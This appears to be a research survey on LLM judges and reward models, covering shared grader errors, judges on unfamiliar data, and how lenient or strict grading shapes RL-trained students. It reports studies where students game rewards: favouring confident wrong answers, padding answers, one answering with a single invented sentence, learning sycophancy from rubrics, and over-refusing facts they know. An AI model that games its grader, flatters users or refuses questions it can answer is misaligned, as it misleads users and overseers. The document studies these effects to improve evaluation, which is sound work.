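These scores are for students built on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash writing the original data. Pairing GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 gave a score of about zero, so the effect is not universal. The judges could not recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written a reply 82.4% of the time. In a later test with GPT-4o and Gemini, rewriting the replies to remove their style cut the leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges therefore seem to reward a familiar style without identifying its source.

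An evaluator that learned from GPT-4 might likewise favour other models that learned from GPT-4. Li and colleagues include this case in their definition but did not test it with a dedicated evaluator. Verdicts may also carry less of a teacher's style than replies do. When students learned from the teacher's choices between replies written by other models, leakage fell to 5.2%.

Models with similar pretraining data could also make the same mistakes without any contact between them. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work on more than 350 language models, in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The developers of Jev and of the assistants do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot check how much of it overlaps.

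### Hard items and disputed labels

Even unrelated judges would share some errors, because some items are harder than others. Suppose half the items are easy, with an error rate of 10%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 50%, and two judges err independently on each item. Each judge is wrong 30% of the time overall, but when the first is wrong, the item is probably hard, and the second is wrong 43% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch's baseline accounts for the criterion and the label but not for how difficult each text is, so difficulty could explain part of the overlap they found.

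Hard items clearly affect the results of the bias tests. For emotional tone, differences between prompts explain 90% of the variation in whether the 2026 assistants changed their verdicts, after allowing for differences between the assistants. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. The rewrites that changed almost every verdict may have damaged the better answer, in which case the judges were right to change their verdicts. Only human judgments of the rewritten answers could show whether this happened.

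Disputed labels have a similar effect. If a human label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer counts as repeating an error. Jev's most confident errors likely include such labels, since raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 that come from panels with several raters. The 96.0% figure therefore probably overstates how many real mistakes the judges share. Disagreement among raters cannot explain all of the shared errors, because the assistants also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

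Researchers could estimate how many errors an evaluator inherits from its starting model by comparing how many it shares with that model and with an unrelated assistant of equal accuracy. Hard items and wrong labels should raise both counts by about the same amount, so a clearly higher count for the starting model would suggest inheritance. Lukassen and colleagues have published the verdicts of Qwen3.8-27B, both decision models built on it, and several other assistants, so anyone could make a first comparison without running a model.

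## Dedicated judges outside the data they were trained on

OS-Shepherd stayed strict on benchmarks from other groups, but those benchmarks also test computer-use agents. A judge that has learned to reject one kind of bad work may do worse when the format, the subject or the models it grades change. It may also become lenient again, which needs to be measured separately.

### Four judges on one another's tests

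Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four early fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare pairs of responses, Prometheus to score single responses, and Auto-J to do both. The table's first three columns give the percentage of verdicts that match the reference, and the last gives the correlation with reference scores on new rubrics.

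| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B, choosing directly | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each response | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.563 |
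| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.743 |

Dedicated judges' performance fell most when the format was unfamiliar, and less when only the data was new. Prometheus did very badly at choosing between two responses, but gained 16 to 32 points when it scored each one separately and the higher score decided the choice. On PandaLM's own test, where the format was familiar, JudgeLM scored less than a point below PandaLM, and Auto-J scored higher than PandaLM.

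The four judges also did poorly on multi-turn conversations, where they agreed with human preferences 49–55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4. To test fairness, Huang and colleagues used LLMBar, which pairs a response that follows the instruction with one that does not. On its ordinary pairs, the judges chose correctly 53–70% of the time and GPT-4 93.5%. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong response looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. The judges scored 16.5–46.8% on these sets, and GPT-4 scored 64.2–76.6%. The judges' low scores suggest that they often preferred the better-looking response.

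Users also could not easily redirect the judges with a new prompt. When prompted to check specifically whether an answer contained invented facts, Auto-J was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% with its usual general prompt. When Huang and colleagues prompted JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept using their old output format.

### Task-specific classifiers

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned these judges into classifiers for one task. To test this, they trained three evaluators on each judge's training data. The first was the assistant Vicuna, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna with its output layer replaced by a small one that directly predicts a class or score. The third was DeBERTa, a text encoder that is about one-twentieth of Vicuna's size and cannot hold a conversation.

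| Evaluator | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.815 |
| Vicuna, classifying | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.831 |
| DeBERTa, classifying | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.813 |

Being able to write gave evaluators almost no advantage. DeBERTa fell behind only on Auto-J's test, possibly because many texts in that test exceed DeBERTa's 512-token limit. On Prometheus's test, the three evaluators' scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. On familiar data, then, the scores depended largely on the training examples and little on whether the evaluator had started as an assistant. However, these correlations would not reveal whether one evaluator was uniformly stricter than another.

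The starting model may matter more on unfamiliar data. A DeBERTa classifier beat all four fine-tuned judges on every adversarial set of LLMBar. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained to write fluent text also come to rate it more highly. But DeBERTa scored below 50% on three of the four sets, so the training examples probably contributed to the errors too.

A more recent experiment also found that specialisation can lower a judge's accuracy in other subjects. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B reasoning model to compare responses, adding one subject at a time. Training on mathematics raised its accuracy from 86.6% to 96.4% in mathematics and from 86.8% to 91.6% in code, but lowered it from 71.9% to 68.9% in safety. Adding safety, after code, raised accuracy in safety from 68.0% to 82.2% but lowered it in mathematics from 94.0% to 92.6%. Training in one subject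 can therefore improve judging in another, but developers have to check each subject because the judge may end up worse than its starting model in some of them.

A judge's own uncertainty can help identify unfamiliar cases. When Huang and colleagues sent GPT-4 the half of the cases on which JudgeLM was least confident, accuracy on a safety test rose from 82.8% to 96.4%, close to GPT-4's 98.8%. Rao and Callison-Burch gained much less from passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to an assistant. However, their assistants repeated most of Jev's confident errors, whereas GPT-4 was far more accurate than JudgeLM on the safety test.

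### JudgeBench and the order of answers

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, *JudgeBench*, from 350 pairs of responses to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, one correct and one incorrect, so differences in style give a judge little help. Each judge sees every pair in both orders and earns credit if it chooses correctly both times, or if it chooses correctly once and calls a tie the other time.

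| Grader | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM 7B | Fine-tuned judge | 13.1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | Fine-tuned judge | 25.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Fine-tuned judge | 34.9% |
| Auto-J 13B | Fine-tuned judge | 36.6% |
| Skywork 8B | Fine-tuned judge | 53.4% |
| Skywork 70B | Fine-tuned judge | 57.4% |
| Five reward models | Reward model | 59.4–64.3% |
| GPT-4o | General assistant | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General assistant | 64.3% |
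| o3-mini, high effort | General assistant | 80.9% |

Eight of the ten fine-tuned judges scored below 50%, which Tan and colleagues treat as chance, but a judge can score below that without preferring wrong answers. A judge that picks a response at random and sticks with it in both orders will score 50%, one that guesses afresh each time will score 25%, and one that always picks the first response will score 0%. If a judge is right with probability p in each order, independently, its score is p², so a judge that is right 70% of the time would score only 49%.

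JudgeLM 7B changed its verdict on 59.7% of the pairs when the responses swapped places. PandaLM lost points by declaring a tie in 479 of 700 comparisons, and one version of Prometheus 2 lost points by giving no usable verdict in 246. PandaLM and JudgeLM can read only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long responses.

The scoring rule also makes reward models look better than fine-tuned judges, because the order of the responses cannot affect their scores. The Skywork judges never declared a tie or gave an unusable verdict, so every inconsistent pair has one right verdict and one wrong one. The 8B judge scored 53.4% and was inconsistent on another 18.9% of pairs, so 62.9% of its individual verdicts were right (53.4% plus half of 18.9%). A Skywork reward model built from the same Llama assistant scored 62.3%. The nine-point gap between their scores therefore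 comes from the judge's inconsistency across the two orders.

Evaluator training helped on these pairs. Without it, the Llama assistants scored 40.9% (8B) and 52.3% (70B), lower than the Skywork judges built from them. Prometheus 2 7B also did far better than its starting model, Mistral 7B, which scored at most 7.4%. With one prompt, Mistral chose the first response in 624 of 700 comparisons.

### Later scores on JudgeBench

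Both kinds of grader have improved greatly since then. *RLBFF* (September 2025) reported 81.4% for a reward model that reasons in text and 76.3% for one that returns only a number. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists 82.0% for RationaleRM, a reward model built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 80.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B.

The best general assistants score higher still. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. They used one verdict per pair and left out ties, which makes the test easier than requiring a correct verdict in both orders. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in their study and 56.6% in the original one. Even if the easier method added ten points to every score, both assistants would still be ahead of the best dedicated evaluators.

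Among small models, dedicated evaluators can still have a clear advantage. The assistant Qwen3 8B scored 64.5% in Norman and colleagues' study, about 15 points below the Skywork reward model of the same size. That reward model also scored 84.1 on *RewardBench 2* (2025), compared with 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading assistant at the time.

General assistants have trouble with unfamiliar tests too. Norman and colleagues compared 21 assistants, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching human preferences on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A grader's good result on one kind of data is weak evidence of how well it will do on another, whether or not it was trained as an evaluator.

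### Newer models and new questions

A fine-tuned judge also has to grade models that did not exist when it was trained. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, presented at ICLR 2026, using responses from two groups of models. The "weak" models, which were older or smaller, answered 17–26% of competition mathematics problems correctly, and the "strong" models answered 42–50% correctly.

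Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect response by the same model, and the judges were trained on either weak or strong responses. GPT-4o wrote the judgments used for training. Each judge started from one of three assistants, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B or Mistral 24B. The training method was supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), or a combination of the two. DPO makes right judgments more probable relative to wrong ones. As on JudgeBench, a judge had to pick the correct response whichever of the two was shown first.

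The study measures three properties:

- Future-proofing is the accuracy of a judge trained on weak responses when it grades strong ones, minus its accuracy on weak ones.
- Backward compatibility compares two judges on weak responses. It is the accuracy of the judge trained on strong responses minus that of the judge trained on weak ones.
- Question generalization is a judge's accuracy on questions absent from its training minus its accuracy on training questions with fresh responses.

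Another measure, the refresh advantage, is how much better a judge does on strong responses when it is trained on strong responses instead of weak ones. The averages below are calculated from the published scores on the mathematics problems.

| Measure | Average, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Refresh advantage | +4.1 | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Backward compatibility | −1.1 | −3.3 to +2.1 |
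| Question generalization | −4.9 | −10.2 to +0.6 |

The three assistants did worse on strong responses even before any judge training, by 3.5 points on average. Most of the drop in the first row may therefore mean that the errors of strong models are harder to spot, though Singh and colleagues conclude from it that judges struggle with newer models. The refresh advantage is better evidence that training data go out of date, because it comes from comparing judges on the same responses. It was positive in all nine cases. It was also always positive on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, but smaller, at 1.3 to 4.4 points.

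Outdated judges, trained on weak responses, still beat their starting models by 6 to 28 points on strong responses to the mathematics problems. Newly trained judges were only slightly less accurate than the old ones on older responses.

Singh and colleagues recommend continual training, which means training an existing judge further on new responses, as a balanced way to keep it up to date. Their published scores give limited support for this. With DPO, one extra pass over the strong responses raised accuracy on them by 3.3 points for the Llama judge and 0.7 points for the Mistral 24B judge, but did not raise it for the Ministral judge. Training a new judge on strong responses raised accuracy by 4.3 to 7.0 points.

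The drop on new questions is more clearly an effect of training. Before judge training, the assistants' accuracy on the two sets of questions differed by only 0.3 points on average. Afterwards, 17 of 18 judges did worse on new questions. The Mistral 24B judges trained with DPO or the combined method were the most accurate but had some of the largest drops, up to 10.2 points. They apparently learned something about the particular questions as well as how to judge. A developer who tests a judge on its training questions, even with fresh responses, will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new ones.

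### When a general assistant changes

A general assistant used through a provider's interface has a different weakness. The provider may replace the model, which can change the scores even when the graded outputs stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of changing the judge by comparing four successive releases of the assistant MiniMax M2 and four sizes of Qwen3.

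Accuracy at choosing between responses changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next, and none of the nine changes was statistically significant. Model size had a larger effect, but only on some data. Accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 61.7% with the 4-billion-parameter one. On PandaLM's test set, even the model with 32 billion parameters was no more accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

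Two graders with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each is right on 80% of yes/no questions, they can disagree on up to 40% of them, and one may err mainly by accepting and the other mainly by rejecting. Yang and colleagues report accuracy, agreement and several biases, but not the direction of errors. The audit of essay scoring described earlier found that an upgrade can change strictness considerably.

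A stronger assistant may not be a better judge either. In *RankJudge* (2026), which tests judges on conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh of 21, below the older Sonnet 4.6. When Opus 4.7 wrote the test conversations, it rose to third, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, and the other rankings hardly changed.

Developers can avoid unannounced changes to a judge by running a model with public weights themselves, and that model does not have to be a dedicated evaluator. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) recommends Qwen3.5 for this purpose. On 720 samples, Qwen3.5's agreement with human labels was only 2.6 points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge tested.

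However, a frozen judge remains as lenient as it was when it was frozen. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two locally run assistants score 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the responses, but it scored 23.0 points above the human average. Qwen2.5 7B gave identical scores for 92.3% and scored 9.5 points above the human average. Part of this offset could be central tendency, a pull toward the middle of the scale, because the responses came from a very small, old model and were probably mostly poor.

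### Lower accuracy or renewed leniency

A judge can do worse on new data because it discriminates less well or because it has become more lenient. The next table gives a constructed example of each, using the equal-variance model.

| | TPR | TNR | Average of the two | d′ | c | Expected pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.56 | 0 | 96.5% |
| New data, weaker discrimination | 86% | 86% | 86% | 2.16 | 0 | 94% |
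| New data, more lenient | 97% | 75% | 86% | 2.56 | −0.60 | 96.5% |

On a test with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, accuracy falls by four points whether the judge becomes worse at telling good outputs from bad or becomes more lenient. A pairwise test would detect the weaker discrimination but not the leniency, even though the more lenient judge accepts two and a half times as many bad outputs as before.

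JudgeBench and the shelf-life study use only pairs of answers, so neither can show whether leniency returns. Most of Huang and colleagues' results come from pairs or correlations. Their test for invented facts grades single answers, but they searched for a suitable threshold for each judge, so the low accuracy suggests that the judges had trouble telling answers with invented facts from those without, rather than a badly placed threshold. One of Yang and colleagues' four datasets also contains single responses, but the published accuracy and rank correlations do not separate lenient errors from strict ones.

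Reporting both error rates, as Sun and colleagues did for OS-Shepherd, solves this problem. An ROC curve adds a separate measure of discrimination. *SeekJudge* (2026), which presents another trained judge for such agents, reports areas under the curve of 0.81, 0.94 and 0.92 on three benchmarks. The judge therefore discriminates less well on the first benchmark, whatever the threshold. To learn whether it also becomes more lenient there, a user would have to keep one threshold and compare the TPR and TNR across benchmarks.

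A single measure of accuracy can miss large differences in the kinds of errors general assistants make as graders. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agreed with experts almost equally well (0.726 and 0.715 on a scale corrected for chance). But Gemini made more than three wrong rejections for every wrong acceptance, while GPT-5.4 made 1.3.

The direction of a grader's errors can also change with the data. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that none of GPT-5.6 Terra's 22 errors in one part of the benchmark were lenient, compared with 65% of its 48 errors in another part. The mix of good and bad answers could explain some of this difference, since a judge can make lenient errors only on bad answers. But the mix cannot explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash made only lenient errors in the part where Terra made none.

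The shelf-life study's data could be used for a similar test of fine-tuned judges, because every response is already labeled correct or incorrect. Judges could grade the responses one at a time, and their TPR and TNR on weak and strong responses would show whether leniency returns when the graded models improve. The judges would first need training on single responses, since the early pairwise judges did poorly at scoring one response at a time.

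## What grader errors do when verdicts become training rewards

A lenient grader makes benchmark scores too high. When it supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, it also changes the model it grades, because training makes accepted answers more probable whether or not they are right. Evaluators such as OS-Shepherd are used partly to supply these rewards cheaply, since even a small training run can need tens of thousands of verdicts. The harm depends on how the algorithm uses the reward and on which wrong answers pass.

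### What group-relative training cancels

GRPO, the algorithm used to train J1 and in the second stage of OS-Shepherd, can also train a model to answer questions. The model being trained (the student) writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is again how far its reward is above or below the group's mean, in standard deviations. If a grader adds a constant to every reward, the mean shifts by the same amount and the advantages do not change. The free offset of a classic reward model is therefore harmless here, because all the answers in a group share a prompt and so receive the same offset.

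Suppose a grader scores four answers 3, 5, 6 and 6 out of 10. A lenient grader that adds 3 to every score gives 6, 8, 9 and 9, and the student learns the same thing. If instead an answer earns 1 for reaching a pass mark of 6 and 0 otherwise, the original grader passes two answers and the lenient one passes all four. The lenient grader's four rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the group.

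Leniency can also matter when the scale has a maximum. If the maximum is 10, a grader that adds 5 to every score would have to give 8, 10, 10 and 10, so it would no longer separate the answer that deserved a 5 from the two that deserved a 6.

### The reward gap between right and wrong answers

With accept-or-reject rewards, a right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns 1 − TNR. The gap between them is:

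TPR − (1 − TNR) = TPR + TNR − 1

This is also the denominator in the formula for correcting a lenient grader's totals. The next table applies it to groups of eight answers, two of them correct, assuming the grader's errors are independent. The strict grader has the lenient grader's two rates, swapped.

| | Lenient | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| TNR | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
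| Reward gap | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Answers accepted, of eight | 6.4 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 30% | 65% | 68% |
| Groups with eight identical verdicts | 16% | 1% | 44% |

The answers the lenient grader accepts are hardly better than the group as a whole, in which 25% are right. The strict grader has the same reward gap, but most of the answers it accepts are right, although it wastes 44% of the groups by rejecting every answer. If six of the eight answers were right, the lenient grader would waste 44% of the groups and the strict one 16%. A lenient grader therefore gives a weak student mostly wrong answers to imitate, and it leaves a strong student fewer groups to learn from than a strict grader would.

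As long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones and the grader's errors are random, training still favours right answers on average, but more slowly. Errors that follow a pattern can make training favour wrong answers. Suppose half of the wrong answers sound confident and pass 98% of the time, while the other half sound hesitant and pass 52% of the time. The overall TNR is still 0.25, but a confident wrong answer gets a higher average reward than a right one (0.98 against 0.96), so training favours confident errors.

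Leniency also removes the incentive to admit ignorance. If "I don't know" earns 0.5 and the student's answer is right with probability q, answering earns more on average when

q·TPR + (1 − q)(1 − TNR) > 0.5

A student rewarded by the balanced grader should therefore answer when q is above 0.5, as it would with a perfect grader. If TNR is below 0.5, even an answer that is certainly wrong earns more than 0.5 on average, so a student rewarded by the lenient grader should always guess.

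### What a student takes from its judge

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs with this reward scheme. The students, two small assistants (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B), learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Each run used GRPO on 750 questions, with eight answers per question, followed by a test on about 750 new questions. A penalty kept the students close to their untrained versions.

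Yue and Vance mainly used five general assistants with 8 to 13 billion parameters as graders. Each saw a question and an answer but no reference answer, and they measured the probability it gave to "Yes, this is correct" instead of having it write a verdict. For comparison, they used the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, an answer key, and a judge that could see the reference answer. They also made graders with errors placed by hand. None of the judges was a dedicated evaluator.

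At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judges were lenient. The judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 49% of the Llama student's wrong answers, and that student learned to answer almost every question. After training with this judge, the student gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

When a judge rewarded particular wrong answers, the effects were mostly limited to the training questions. Yue and Vance measured this by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

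| Grader's error | Share of the effect that carries over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A grader's errors carry over to the student model when they depend on a feature the student can detect in a new question or in its own answer. Memorising that one wrong date earned a reward doesn't help the student with the next question, but it can apply a preference for long answers anywhere. Errors in which every judge accepts a wrong answer carry over more than errors specific to one judge, and half to two thirds of the shared error comes from the form of the answer and the kind of question. Graders from different companies share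 many errors, so replacing one with another may leave the most transferable errors in place.

Leniency could do far more damage without the penalty on changes. Two Llama students trained without it by the lenient Qwen judge answered 38.6% of new questions correctly, down from 74.9% before training, although two Qwen students improved slightly. In another run without the penalty, a student answered 590 of 718 new questions with a single invented sentence that its judge accepted.

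Accurate verdicts on individual answers also carried over little to new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained student with the untrained student following a simple rule: sample 32 answers per question, and abstain on the questions where those answers agree least. On a scale from 0 to 100, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those trained with the reference-reading judge scored 1.0 above it. The graders' information about the correct answers fixed only about one answer in a hundred on these questions.

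### What tightening the judge achieves

To make the lenient Qwen judge stricter, Yue and Vance first told it to say "Yes" only if it was certain. It still accepted 76% of the Llama student's answers, compared with 80% before, so they raised the threshold on its probability. The next table shows the results for the Llama student on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works. The judge's rates come from the untrained student's answers, and the last column covers capitals of former states that the student knew before training.

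| Judge's threshold | TPR | TNR | Student right | Student wrong | "I don't know" | Score | Former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 87% | 51% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 82% | 68% | 6% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| 0.94 | 58% | 94% | 50% | 2% | 48% | 74.3 | 88% |
| 0.98 | 44% | 98% | 38% | 0% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Answer key | – | – | 79% | 11% | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |

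Tightening the judge's threshold nearly eliminated wrong answers, but the student never scored higher than it did with the lenient threshold. At 0.80, the judge accepted as many answers as the key did and had the largest reward gap of the four (0.56), yet the student stopped giving many answers it had been getting right. For the Qwen student, which knew fewer of the answers, a threshold that accepted half the answers raised the score from 65.5 to 70.4, excluding one run in which the student refused almost everything. The best threshold therefore depends on the student as well as the judge.

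The refusals also depended on the kind of question. Across four judges at their strictest setting, Llama students refused to name 89–98% of the former capitals they had known, but only 1–6% of present-day ones. For example, the untrained Llama student said "Rome" in all 32 samples when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire. After training with the strictest judge, it said "I don't know", although it still named Kazakhstan's capital. The judge had given "Rome" a probability of 0.96 for a similar training question about the Roman Republic, just below its threshold of about 0.98.

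To find the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another strict judge. The 750 training questions included twelve about former capitals that the student answered correctly. Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those twelve.

| Right answers rejected, of twelve | Former capitals Llama refused on new questions | Former capitals Qwen refused on new questions |
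|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Strictness in general caused some refusals, as the first row shows, but four verdicts were enough to make Llama refuse most questions in the category. The effect also appeared without a strict grader. In a version that accepted as many answers as the key, rejecting the twelve raised Llama's refusals of former capitals from 5% to 90%. Llama still abstained on only 6–8% of all new questions, so a developer who watched only the overall rate would have missed the change.

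The students still knew most of the capitals they refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", students of the four strict judges gave the right capital for 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of those they had refused. A majority vote of five judges, tightened to the same acceptance rate, still made students refuse 85% and 95% of the former capitals, because the judges doubted the same right answers.

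Moving the threshold replaces one kind of error with another, even when the average rates look good. If a judge is slightly less confident about one kind of right answer, a high threshold can make it reject nearly all answers of that kind, and the student may then generalise that rejection further than the judge does. The evidence comes from short factual answers and small student models. Yue and Vance found no such concentration of errors in one attempt on a different refusal task, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

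### Rubrics that reward agreement

A student can detect agreement with the user in almost any conversation, so a reward for it should generalise well. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested this with rubrics for prosocial values such as supportiveness and empathy. The researchers searched 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies, and chose 20. Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy.

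A general assistant graded replies while Llama 3.2 3B trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. The grader used a rubric for each value and another that rewarded the value's conceptual opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers measured how often each trained model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The rate averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasised a value, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral rubric. The rate was higher with the emphasising rubric than with its opposite for all 20 values. The average difference between the two grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, and it had not levelled off.

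The effect is small, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment still shows that a grader that follows its rubric can teach sycophancy without being sycophantic itself, because the rubric can tell it to reward agreement. GRPO does not cancel a bonus for agreement, since some replies in a group agree with the user and others do not. Training a separate evaluator would not help if it applied the same rubric faithfully.

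### Rewards that ignore needless and false content

A rubric can also make a reward lenient by omitting things. Usually, a grader checks whether an answer contains each item on a list, and the reward is the weighted share of items present. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, point out that this measures only recall, meaning how much of the desired content the answer covers. A false or irrelevant sentence does not lower the reward unless an item forbids it. In RubricHub, a common source of such rubrics, about 90% of items require something to be present and fewer than 9% require something to be absent.

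They added a measure of precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. To judge necessity, a grader first matches sentences to rubric items. Each item has one point of credit, which its matching sentences share equally, so two sentences that make the same point get half each. The grader then sets the credit a sentence needs to count as necessary. The final reward, called FORK, combines precision P and recall R:

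reward = (1 + β²)·P·R / (β²·P + R)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight. Suppose an answer covers 80% of the weighted items, and four of its ten sentences are necessary and correct. With β = 1, its reward is 0.53. If the student adds ten sentences of padding, precision falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the reward drops to 0.32. The usual reward would be 0.8 for both versions.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with several rewards. GPT-5.4 then measured recall and precision. In a separate evaluation, it compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's without seeing the rubric.

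| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against the untrained model | Length relative to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Usual coverage reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage plus two general items on necessity and accuracy | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Overall preference over the untrained model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
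| FORK, asking directly whether each sentence is necessary | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 1.8 |
| FORK, using shared credit | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The usual reward produced long answers that covered more rubric items but lost nearly every comparison. A more accurate grader would probably not have prevented this, because the reward did not measure most of what was wrong with the answers. Checking every sentence worked much better than adding two rubric items about necessity and accuracy, which hardly helped, perhaps because the many other items outweighed them.

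The overall-preference reward did almost as well as FORK in the comparisons, though it covered fewer items. The grader picks the better of two answers, so there is no pass mark to set too low. The reward also trains the student on nearly the same comparison that the test uses, which favours it in the comparisons.

All these rewards came from one general assistant, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had not been trained as an evaluator. Ryu and colleagues chose it from five candidates because its judgments correlated best with the majority verdicts of three leading assistants. The correlation was 0.70 for factual correctness but only 0.53 when the grader judged necessity directly. Correlation does not measure whether a grader is biased towards acceptance, and the three leading assistants may share such a bias.

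### Separate graders and self-grading

Some developers train a separate grader before they train the student. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generative reward model (one that writes text) trained on scores from several leading models. The training label for each rubric item was the median of those scores. Like the filter for OS-Shepherd's training data, the median removes one model's occasional leniency but keeps leniency that most of the models share.

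Other laboratories have the model being trained grade its own answers. On the Kimi website, the Chinese company Moonshot describes training its model Kimi K2 with checkable rewards where possible, and with the model's own rubric-based feedback on tasks such as writing a research report. According to *Kimi K2*, Nain's summary of the technical report, Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on preference data for this role. The model then ranks its answers by comparing them in pairs, so being equally lenient toward all of them doesn't change the ranking.

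*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar choice. DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and has dropped classic reward models. For the remaining tasks, the model in training also acts as a generative reward model and grades answers against rubrics. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train both the model's grading and its answers, and says this needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. This grader is a general assistant whose training includes evaluation, so it fits neither of the usual categories. DeepSeek calls the model's scoring highly robust, but its description of the method gives no TPR or TNR.

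A model that grades its own answers may overlook the same mistake in both writing and grading. Yue and Vance tested a simple form of self-grading. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the student. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded that answer, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over six student-dataset pairs, training with these rewards scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key. It also preserved about nine in ten of the former capitals.

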